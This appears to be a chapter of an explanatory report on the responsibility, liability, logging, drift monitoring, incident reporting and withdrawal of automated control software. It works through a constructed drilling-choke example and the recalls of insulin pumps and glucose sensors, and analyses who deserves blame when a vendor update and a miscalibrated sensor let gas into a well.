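Le Coze and Antonsen point out that software developers and others far from a process can become part of what keeps it safe, depending on what their work connects to. Rounding a friction figure, for example, is ordinary office work until somebody connects the model to a choke. A modeller who isn't told about the connection can't foresee the harm the rounding could cause and hardly deserves blame for it. Telling developers what their figures control therefore makes the well safer and makes it fairer to expect care from them.

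### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would produce such harms. The argument has six steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine's operating manual gives the operator this knowledge and control. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from it.
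3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so no manual can predict all its behaviour. If it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither the operator nor the manufacturer has enough knowledge or control.
5. The machine can't take the responsibility instead.
6. So nobody is responsible for the harm those actions cause.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. An owner who burns the house down while using the candle normally is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Giving up learning machines would avoid the responsibility gap, but Matthias does not consider that realistic.

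The third step applies to less software than it may seem to. It fits the building-cooling program that tried uncertain settings in 5 percent of its decisions, but it fits poorly where a learned policy stays fixed until the vendor releases a new version, because the vendor can test that version first. People may still fail to predict what a fixed policy does, but they can't say that the machine changed after they gave up control of it.

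The fourth step depends on what a person has to foresee. Nobody can predict which pipe connection the choke program will mishandle, but a company that accepts an estimate of one dangerous command every ten years has foreseen that kind of event and chosen to go ahead. In a footnote about a learning elevator, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers, but he calls that a different point. For anyone deciding on a handover, it is the main point, because people have time to think when they decide to sell or deploy a system.

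If the company deploys the program with untested limits and the program damages the well, the company deserves blame for deploying it, even if nobody could have predicted the particular command. If the company had good evidence and strong protection, and harm happened anyway, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same is true of many accidents that don't involve learning machines. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and society bears the loss.

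*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Ryan and colleagues discuss the philosopher Munch's more positive view, that a gap can spare people unfair blame and the burden of deciding. They reject leaving gaps alone, because unclear duties expose people to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from mistakes. Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of responsibility. It can be tolerable for a harm to be nobody's fault, but not for a gauge to be nobody's job to calibrate, because such a gauge is dangerous whoever is to blame.

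Blame may be missing for a second reason, which Matthias's argument doesn't depend on. If five companies each make a small compromise that looks reasonable, the combined result can be reckless even though no single compromise seems to deserve much blame. This "problem of many hands" is older than modern AI, and Thompson, who named it, has used the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill as an example. Thompson proposes creating extra bodies with a duty of oversight and giving conflicting responsibilities to different parties. Handing a decision to software probably makes the problem worse because it involves more companies.

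Organisations can fill part of the gap. A company can pay, apologise and change its practices even when investigators can't identify one employee at fault. Porter and colleagues hold that institutions can deserve blame through their members, and Matthias said in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

A person or company can also owe an explanation without deserving blame. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an apology and an account of what happened, because he had an obligation to avoid hitting people and he hit the child. Giubilini is writing about doctors who make the final decision themselves, but the reasoning also applies to closed-loop control. A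 drilling company has an obligation to keep reservoir fluid out of the well, and it still has that obligation when a program moves the choke. To give a useful explanation afterwards, the company needs records of what the program did.

### Who gets the blame in practice

Blame is fair when it falls on the people who had knowledge and control, but it often falls on whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

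Elish's first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level, and the auxiliary tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also left recurring blockages unresolved. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that cover only their mistakes.

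The second case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. Elish presents the pilots as another moral crumple zone. In 2023 a lower French court acquitted Airbus and Air France, finding some errors but no certain causal link to the crash. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that an appeals court overturned this in May 2026, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum €225,000. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The case may not be over, since Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009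 Atlantic Crash* (2026) says the legal battle is set to continue.

The result was different in criminal law after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but point out that nobody was held criminally liable for well-documented engineering failures.

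These cases show that moral crumple zones can form, but not how often, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. Flight 447 also shows that the first account of who was to blame can be corrected, although a correction that takes 17 years does little for the people blamed in the meantime.

*The liability-sink argument* concerns compensation. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) considers software that recommends a treatment, which a clinician can accept or replace. If the clinician accepts a wrong recommendation, a patient in England can sue the software company or the clinician. A claim against the company may require proof of a defect inside opaque software. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the hospital can pay because employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but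 the court must first find the clinician at fault. A clinician who then seeks a contribution from the software company faces the same problem of proof, and a contract may have ruled the claim out.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters who is named in a claim even if the hospital pays, because a lawsuit can still damage a clinician's career and personal life, and a developer that never pays has little reason to improve its product beyond what profit requires.

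The argument is plausible given the incentives, but it isn't based on a count of claims. Most of the other evidence concerns what clinicians expect. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist predicted that "it's still going to be the doctor" who is at fault. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* and identified "delegating action without delegating responsibility" as a theme. Such fears can affect whether staff use the software, but they don't establish who pays. Court judgments and settlements would be better evidence of that.

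Who is liable could depend on the mode of control. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a medical review, suggests that the developer is liable when an autonomous tool is used correctly, and the clinician is liable when the tool only assists. This is a rule of thumb, not the law, but if courts adopted it, advisory mode would leave more of the liability with the clinician than closed-loop mode, even where the clinician had little real chance to catch the error. Lawton and colleagues, like Woods, would prefer software that supplies evidence but makes no recommendation, which leaves the clinician a real decision to be liable for.

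### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations supply and use AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the developer or vendor, must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses it, has duties under Article 26 that read like a checklist for a handover:

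- Follow the provider's instructions for use.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and representative.
- Monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider if it may present a serious risk.
- Keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

As adopted in 2024, the Act set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Much published guidance still gives the original dates, so a deployer should take the date from the current consolidated text.

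Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it doesn't mention drilling. The choke program could still be high-risk if it counts as a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under other EU law. Software that sets insulin doses is more clearly high-risk, because medical devices of that kind normally need such an assessment. A one-line control law written entirely by an engineer is generally not AI under the Act.

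The Act provides for fines but gives an injured person no claim for compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability and withdrew it in 2025. The more important text for compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence, and it addresses several of the problems that Lawton and colleagues found in the older rules:

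| Question | Older rules, as Lawton and colleagues describe them for England and Wales | Revised EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Apparently not, unless it comes with hardware | Yes, including AI |
| Do later updates count? | No, defects are judged at the time of supply | Yes, while the manufacturer controls them |
| Who has to prove the defect? | The injured person | The injured person, but courts can order disclosure and presume a defect in some complex cases |

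Only people can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. A worker burned in a blowout could claim, but the company that lost the well could not. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, although a substantial update can make one count as a new product. The directive doesn't change the law in England.

US law is less uniform, because states make most injury law. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. It held Tesla liable for about $243 million, mostly punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that an inattentive human doesn't automatically bear all the liability.

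For medical devices, however, the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) bars many state-law claims against the maker of a device that has passed the most demanding form of federal approval, as some automated insulin systems have. The decision doesn't bar malpractice claims against the doctor, so the liability-sink argument may be stronger for those devices in the United States than the version based on English law suggests.

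### A bad update on the constructed well

Suppose the choke program has always used a mud density that an engineer enters by hand. The model developer writes a new version that reads the density from a sensor at the start of each pump stop. The developer tells the vendor that the sensor must be accurate to within 0.5 percent. The vendor installs the update overnight and mentions only "improved density tracking" in the accompanying note.

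The rig's density sensor is two months overdue for calibration, because nothing important depended on it before. It reads 2.5 percent too high. When the driller next stops the pumps, the program calculates a mud column of 452.5 bar instead of 441.5, and a pressure at the bottom of the well of 479.5 bar instead of the true 468.5. The program opens the choke to bring the pressure down while friction is also falling, so the true pressure drops by 0.5 bar per second and reaches the pore pressure after 17 seconds.

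At that moment, the screen shows 471 bar and a program that seems to be correcting a dangerously high pressure. Even with an accurate display, the driller would need about 30 seconds to take over. The company's specification called for limits based on friction and pressure calculations separate from the program's, which would have stopped the fall in pressure at 462.5 bar after 12 seconds. But the integrator had connected the limits to the program's own model, so they contained the same 11-bar error. Gas enters the well and injures a worker at the surface. Repairs and lost time cost the company €4 million.

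The update, the sensor error and the shared model each caused the harm, since without any one of them the gas would have stayed out. So did the driller's decision to stop the pumps, which was entirely correct. Causing the harm is therefore a poor guide to blame:

| Party | Caused it? | Task | Blame | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driller | Yes, by stopping the pumps | Run the connection, supervise the program | None on these facts, but owes an account of what happened | Unlikely |
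| Drilling company | Yes | Calibrate sensors, control the software version | Substantial: it ran a version that its safety case didn't cover | Likely to the worker, through insurance or employment law |
| Integrator | Yes | Install separate limits | Substantial: it departed from the specification | Possible, for negligence or breach of contract |
| Vendor | Yes | Test updates and explain their effects | Substantial: it knew the sensor had become critical and said nothing | Possible to the worker as manufacturer, and to the company under the contract |
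| Model developer | Yes | State what the model needs | Little: it gave the vendor the accuracy requirement | Possible if its model was a defective component |
| Program | Yes | Set the back pressure | None | None |

Some of these judgements would change with the facts. If the vendor had given the company a month's notice of the new sensor requirement, most of the vendor's blame would move to the company. If the driller had seen a working second gauge and ignored it for ten minutes, the driller would deserve some blame too. Three parties can each deserve substantial blame at once, so finding fault with the company doesn't excuse the vendor.

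The €4 million loss may be divided differently in practice. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, say €200,000, and the company can't recover from the integrator, it bears the other €3.8 million. Many oilfield contracts go further with "knock-for-knock" clauses, under which each party pays for injuries to its own people and damage to its own property, whoever was at fault. These clauses avoid long disputes and simplify insurance, but they also give a vendor less financial reason to write a careful update notice.

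### Terms to settle beforehand

Ryan and colleagues' method for reviewing responsibilities builds on earlier work on finding duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. At the well, the accuracy requirement was not communicated beyond the vendor. A contract and an internal plan can deal with many failures of these kinds before the program starts adjusting the choke.

**A named decision owner.** One person at the drilling company should approve closed-loop control and every change to its conditions. Under Porter and colleagues' criteria, the job must be achievable and free of conflict, so it suits the person who already approves each stage of testing and has no responsibility for the schedule. The driller on shift should not be the owner of each back-pressure value, because nobody can own a decision they have only 17 seconds to reverse. The owner also needs the power to refuse,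 or they would become a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions they could not control.

Any driller should be able to return the well to the fallback without asking permission or facing a penalty for a false alarm. The model developer and vendor also need a way to raise the alarm, since they may learn of a fault from another customer first. They should not be able to switch the program off remotely during a connection, when an abrupt stop could let fluid into the well. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter "liability firebreaks" where an action is irreversible. For the well, that could mean never letting a command that can break rock depend on a chain of approvals in which each company assumes another has checked.

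**Access to logs.** AbuBaha and colleagues want closed-loop heart devices to record their full state, and when and why they took each action. In the incident, the decisive entries would be the software version and the density the program used. If only the vendor holds them, the company and the injured worker depend on a likely defendant for their evidence. The company should keep its own copy for much longer than the six months in the AI Act, because the revised product liability directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

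**Notice of updates.** The vendor should install nothing without the decision owner's written approval. Its notice should list every change to an input, limit or assumption, including changes the vendor considers minor. The contract should let the company stay on the old version, with support, while it tests the new one. Otherwise the company may have to install the new version before testing it to avoid losing support.

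**Indemnity.** An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's loss. The parties can keep a knock-for-knock arrangement for ordinary accidents and make exceptions for an update installed without notice, a missing calibration or a departure from the specification. In the incident, an exception for unannounced updates, capped at €3 million, would reduce the company's loss from €3.8 million to €1 million. The indemnity is worth little if the vendor can't pay, so the company should ask for proof of insurance. Under the revised directive, these clauses can't reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured worker. They can only determine which company finally bears the cost.

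## Running, changing and withdrawing the delegation

A contract can settle who pays for a bad update, but somebody still has to notice it. While the choke program runs, the company needs records good enough to explain any decision and a regular measurement to check whether the program's assumptions still fit the well.

### Records that explain a decision

An investigator should be able to work out from the record why the program chose a value and whether anything changed it before it reached the choke. The table shows such a record for one moment in the constructed well, when the pumps have slowed to half speed.

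| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with each sensor's serial number | Pump speed 50 percent, gauge A 20.9 bar, gauge B 21.1 bar |
| Figures inside the model | Mud column 441.5 bar, friction 6 bar |
| Value requested and result predicted | 21 bar, giving 468.5 bar at the bottom |
| Active limits, and any change they made | 15 to 30 bar, no change |
| What the equipment did | Back pressure reached 21 bar after 2 seconds |
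| Software version and settings | Version 3.2, settings of 4 March |
| Mode, overrides and reasons | Closed loop, no override |

The model's internal figures are easy to leave out, but after the bad update described earlier, an engineer could have used them to find the density error in minutes.

The records come from several machines, so their clocks must agree. Suppose the choke correctly starts to open two seconds after the mud begins moving. If the choke controller's clock is five seconds behind, the combined log will show the choke opening three seconds before the mud moved, and investigators may wrongly blame the program for opening it too early. In *Automatisert rapportering av feil og hendelser*, a Sintef study of automatic fault reporting, Wille, Hauge and colleagues (2022) recommend synchronising the logs of systems that work together and describing more clearly what each logged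 signal means.

A learned policy may not give a readable reason that the company can record. If the company keeps the exact inputs and a copy of the software version, engineers can rerun the decision and change one input at a time to see which one changed the value. A language-model agent may answer differently on a rerun, so the company also needs to log the full text the agent received and every command it issued.

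### A chart that detects drift

Drift is the growing mismatch between the conditions the software was built for and the conditions it now runs in. CISA and its partner agencies warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. In the well, the mud may thicken or a gauge may slowly lose its calibration, and neither change produces an error message.

A simple monitor tracks one number:

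gap = measured pressure at the bottom − predicted pressure

Before each pipe connection, while the pumps are running steadily, the monitor averages ten minutes of readings from the gauge near the drill bit and subtracts the model's prediction to get the gap between them. Suppose that over the first 100 connections, when engineers had checked that everything worked, the gaps averaged zero with a standard deviation of 1 bar, so about two thirds of them were within 1 bar of zero. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the expected number of false alarms per year can be calculated for each possible threshold on a rig that makes 500 connections a year.

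| Threshold, in either direction | False alarms | Average number of connections needed to detect a real 3-bar error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bar | 23 a year | 1.2 |
| 3 bar | 1.4 a year | 2 |
| 4 bar | 1 in 32 years | 6.3 |

The company could set a warning at a gap of 2 bar and revert to the fallback at 4 bar. If each warning leads to a ten-minute check, checking the false ones takes less than four hours a year. At a gap of 4 bar, the well still has 4.5 bar of its usual 8.5 bar margin.

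The crew should find the cause of any warning before stopping the pumps, because the fallback has a smaller margin than the program. With the pumps off, the fallback holds 462.5 bar, only 2.5 bar above the pore pressure. If the cause is a mud column 3 bar lighter than the model assumes, the pressure would fall to 459.5 bar under the fallback and fluid would enter the well.

Real readings contain more outliers than a normal distribution predicts. If one reading in 1,000 arrives badly garbled, these alone cause a needless reversion every two years. The monitor can avoid most of these reversions by taking a second reading before it reverts, unless the measured pressure is already close to a limit.

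Averaging the gaps is a better way to catch a small, lasting error. A 1-bar error would take about six connections to trigger a warning, and that warning would look like one of the usual false alarms. The average of 16 gaps varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.25 bar if the gaps are independent. Checking that average every 16 connections against a threshold of 0.75 bar gives one false alarm in about 12 years and an 84 percent chance of catching a 1-bar error at the first full check.

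Because recalibration can hide a faulty gauge, the company should calculate the gap before each recalibration and also chart the friction figure. The chart covers only periods when the pumps are on, so if the gauge can store its pumps-off readings and send them later, the company should chart those separately.

False alarms can do harm as well as waste time. Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026) reproduces a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice about pumps that wrongly detected blocked tubing. The pumps then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault. A needless reversion is less dangerous in the well because the fallback keeps controlling the pressure.

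### Glucose sensors that read too low

The drift chart depends on a measurement that the controller doesn't use. Many people with diabetes rely on a single glucose sensor. In November 2025, Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* reports that the problem came from manufacturing and that the alert covered about 3 million sensors distributed in the United States.

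As of 14 November, ten days before its letter to customers, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. All the deaths and all but about 60 of the injuries occurred outside the United States, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths*. The FDA issued an early alert in December. By January 2026 it had placed the recall in its most serious class, and the count had reached 860 serious injuries, still with seven deaths (American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors*). These reports do not prove that the sensor caused the harm in each case.

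Abbott says it found the fault in internal testing. A single user would have struggled to notice it, because a falsely low reading looks like an ordinary low one. The maker can compare many sensors with a reference, as a company with 20 rigs can compare 20 charts.

The FDA's alert concerns decisions that people might make because of a false reading, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. The Libre 3 Plus can also send readings to some automated insulin pumps. Suppose a sensor reads 80 milligrams per decilitre too low, and the pump's program aims for 110. The program holds the reading at 110 while the true level is 190, above the usual upper limit of 180. If the program stops insulin at a reading of 70, it stops at a true level of 150. The display looks normal throughout, as the well's display did when the back-pressure gauge read 10 bar too high. If the error is large enough,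 the lack of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis.

The opposite error, a reading that is too high, is also dangerous because a pump acting on it could give too much insulin and cause severe hypoglycaemia. *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (Epocrates, 2024) reports that Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors for this fault in 2024. A finger-prick blood test measures glucose independently and reveals either error. Serial numbers in the log let a company trace which decisions relied on a recalled sensor or pressure gauge.

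### Which incidents drilling companies report

Norwegian oil companies must notify the offshore regulator of well control incidents and of unplanned disturbances to control systems, but the rules are much less clear about smaller faults in automation. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023) examines what companies record. Sintef carried out the study for the regulator in 2021 and later translated it. The researchers held nine group interviews with 37 people from oil companies, drilling companies and vendors, and a half-day workshop with eight industry representatives.

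Companies reported downtime and the vendor whose equipment had caused it most systematically. They had no common rules on which automation faults and near misses to report or how to classify them, so the reports depended on who was on duty. Some people telephoned or sent an email that nobody had to acknowledge, while others entered the same event in several systems. Interviewees also described pressure to shift responsibility and cost, because the category chosen for an incident can determine which company has to fix the problem. In a separate six-month study of one offshore facility, more than half of the equipment fault reports listed the type of failure as "other" or "unknown".

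Some rigs already had better technology, a drilling recorder that stored the measurements, commands, screens and alarms from an operation. When something seemed wrong, the driller could press a button to mark the moment, and the recorder emailed the people responsible, but no formal rule required them to follow up.

The interviewees worried that extra reporting would add to drillers' workload and distract them from the well. Sintef therefore favoured automatic reporting. Five of its ten recommendations to the industry concern what companies report and share:

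- Register incidents automatically.
- Agree on what to report and how to classify it.
- Create a category for faults in control and information systems.
- Share incidents between companies through a joint forum.
- Learn from data already collected, such as how often an automated system stepped in to prevent trouble.

The other five concern the people who report. Sintef wanted companies to involve users in development, avoid giving drillers new reporting tasks, include faults in simulator training, provide one simple reporting system, and revise the driller's duties as automation grows. It asked the regulator to push for common guidelines and more systematic handling of incidents, follow up suppliers as well as oil companies, encourage automatic registration, and consider formal training requirements for drillers.

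The interviews are good evidence that these gaps existed, but they can't show how many incidents went unrecorded. Aviation offers a practical model. Airlines analyse recorded data after flights and sort deviations into three levels of severity. For a minor deviation, the pilot may get only an automatic email. Airlines must not use the data to punish individuals. One operator found from the data that its helicopters were taking off with their noses too low, and corrected the habit before it caused an accident.

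### What has changed since the study

In a 2022 follow-up, Wille and colleagues set out the conditions for automatic reporting. Companies need an unambiguous definition of each event, and must decide which reports to send to people and which to leave for them to look up, or the reports become noise. The researchers also suggested that the regulator consider collecting information about problems that haven't yet become formal deviations.

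The regulator has since become stricter about how companies introduce automation. Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* describes its December 2025 audit of the oil company Vår Energi. The company had accepted two automated drilling products based on the vendors' own assessments and good experience elsewhere in the industry. For three other technologies it had used its general change procedure, which contained no criteria for showing that a new technology was fit for use. In February 2026 Havtil ordered the company to set criteria for developing, testing and using such systems before putting them into operation.

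The assurance company DNV and the oil company Equinor have introduced a shared way to classify incidents, with fewer categories and neutral language meant to discourage blame (Oilfield Technology's *DNV and Equinor introduce the Event Learning Taxonomy CLUE*). That may help with inconsistent categories. But neither the audit order nor a classification scheme specifies which overrides a driller should report, so each company still needs its own rule.

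### Overrides and near misses

People often override the program before any harm has occurred. The cause may be a bad command, a badly designed screen or a driller who misunderstood the situation, and the company can learn from all of these.

Near misses are also far more common than accidents. With the earlier figures, each rig has one dangerous command every ten years and one harmful event every 1,000 years. A company with 20 rigs should therefore expect two dangerous commands a year but only one harmful event every 50 years. If it investigates only harmful events, it may learn nothing during the working life of the program.

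Ottermo and colleagues found that companies typically recorded some overrides, such as switching off an anti-collision system after a sensor failed. They rarely or never recorded routine overrides, where a crew avoids a function because it tends to cause stoppages and error messages. Companies often regarded this as improper use, which gives a crew a reason not to report it. Yet avoiding the function may remove a safeguard, and is a sign to the designer that the function doesn't suit the work. Typing errors, confused units and wrong limits supplied by another company also went largely unreported, because they cause no downtime that a report would need to explain.

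For the well, the log should record every override automatically, and the driller can choose a reason from a short list after the connection. If drillers override the program in one connection out of 20, they will have to give only 25 reasons a year. The company should not treat a fall in overrides as proof of improvement, because drillers may have stopped checking. An engineer should also review some connections in which nobody intervened.

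### Deciding which changes need new tests

Repeating every test after every software change would discourage useful repairs, so the company can sort changes by what they could affect.

| Change | Tests before use |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the driller's screen | Simulator session with drillers |
| Replacement gauge of the same type | Calibration, then a check through the real data link |
| Security patch to the computer | Timing tests and deliberate faults on the real controllers |
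| New input, limit, model or learned policy | The full sequence, with a new failure-free count |
| New kind of well | A new safety case, and any tests it requires |

The company should give little weight to a vendor's description of a change as "minor", since the update that let gas into the well also sounded minor. Ottermo and colleagues found that vendors kept registers of their software versions but differed in how they assessed the risk of a change before making it. If nobody can say whether a change could alter a command or its timing, the company should assume that it could.

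The FDA has a way to approve some changes in advance. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a medical device. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the pass marks and how users will learn of the update.
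- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol. If an update fails the stated tests, the plan doesn't cover it. A plan for an insulin program might let the manufacturer retrain the glucose forecast on newer data if its worst errors stay within a set limit. Extending the program from adults to young children would normally need a new application.

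The approach suits repeated, well-understood updates, but its quality is limited by that of the tests chosen in advance. AbuBaha and colleagues see such plans as part of a move towards oversight throughout a product's life. They also note that most AI tools cleared so far are narrow and that the approval routes don't yet account for adaptive closed-loop behaviour.

The drilling company could agree a similar plan with its vendor. The plan might let the vendor prepare a new friction model, provided the model keeps the same inputs and limits and passes tests on 30,000 simulated connections and 300 deliberate faults. The company would still choose when to install it, and would start on one rig with the old version ready to restore.

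An FDA plan lets the manufacturer make certain changes without asking the regulator again. It doesn't by itself give a hospital the right to refuse an update, so that right has to come from the contract. For the well, the terms proposed earlier give the decision owner that right. A driller who hasn't been trained on a new version should also be able to stay in the fallback. Urgent security patches are the hardest case, because waiting also carries a risk. The company can disconnect the program from outside networks while it tests the patch or, if it can't disconnect it, run the well without the program.

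### Withdrawing the program

People find it hard to stop a system they have paid for, particularly when each problem looks small. The company should therefore write down its reasons for withdrawal before the program starts.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A confirmed gap of more than 4 bar, or a failed condition of the safety case | Fallback at once, with no pump stop until the crew knows the cause |
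| A request that would bring the well within 2.5 bar of a limit | Back at least one stage of testing |
| More than five reversions in 100 connections | Advisory mode until engineers have explained each one |
| Nobody can confirm which version is running | No use of the program |
| Fewer than four drillers on the rig have made ten manual connections in the past year | No new closed-loop wells until they have |

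The exact numbers are matters of judgement, and the company can revise them between wells. Nobody should loosen one during an operation to avoid a delay. If the decision owner wants an exception, someone outside the project should have to approve it.

A fallback that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. If it develops a hidden fault once every ten years, it is out of order 5 percent of the time with annual tests and about 0.4 percent with monthly ones. The crew can test the fallback inside a newly cased section of the well, where a pressure error does little harm because steel pipe and cement separate the mud from the rock.

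An instruction to stop using a device also works only if people have an alternative. In October 2026 the FDA told hospitals that had an alternative to stop using certain glucose meters until a software update arrived, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Stop Using Affected Nova StatStrip Gen 2.0 Glucose Meters* (2026). Other hospitals had to keep using the meters, with extra instructions, even though the FDA had put them in its most serious recall class.

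Withdrawing the delegation becomes harder each year as the company loses the ability to do the task by hand. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI. Suppose a company has 40 drillers who can all control the choke by hand, replaces 15 percent of its drillers each year, and trains the newcomers only with the software. About 18 of the original drillers remain after five years. After ten years about eight remain, enough to crew two rigs, and they may be out of practice.

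Equipment disappears in a similar way. A company may remove the manual choke panel to save space, or find that nobody makes parts for the old controller. Keeping an old controller in working order, as the owners did in the building tests by Luo and colleagues, costs money every year, and the benefit isn't visible until somebody needs the controller.

The work can also come to depend on the software. In the constructed well, a constant back pressure can still leave 4 bar to spare if there is no weak layer higher up. If good results lead the company to plan a well with only 12 bar between the limits, a constant back pressure would leave nothing to spare, because friction changes by 12 bar when the pumps stop. The crew could then withdraw the program only by changing the well plan, perhaps in the middle of drilling.

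The company should therefore budget from the start for the fallback, its spare parts and manual practice as running costs of the program. Before approving each new well, it should also check that the crew could finish or safely abandon the well without the software. If the crew couldn't, the company should choose a different well plan or treat the program as essential equipment, which requires much stronger evidence than a program people can switch off.
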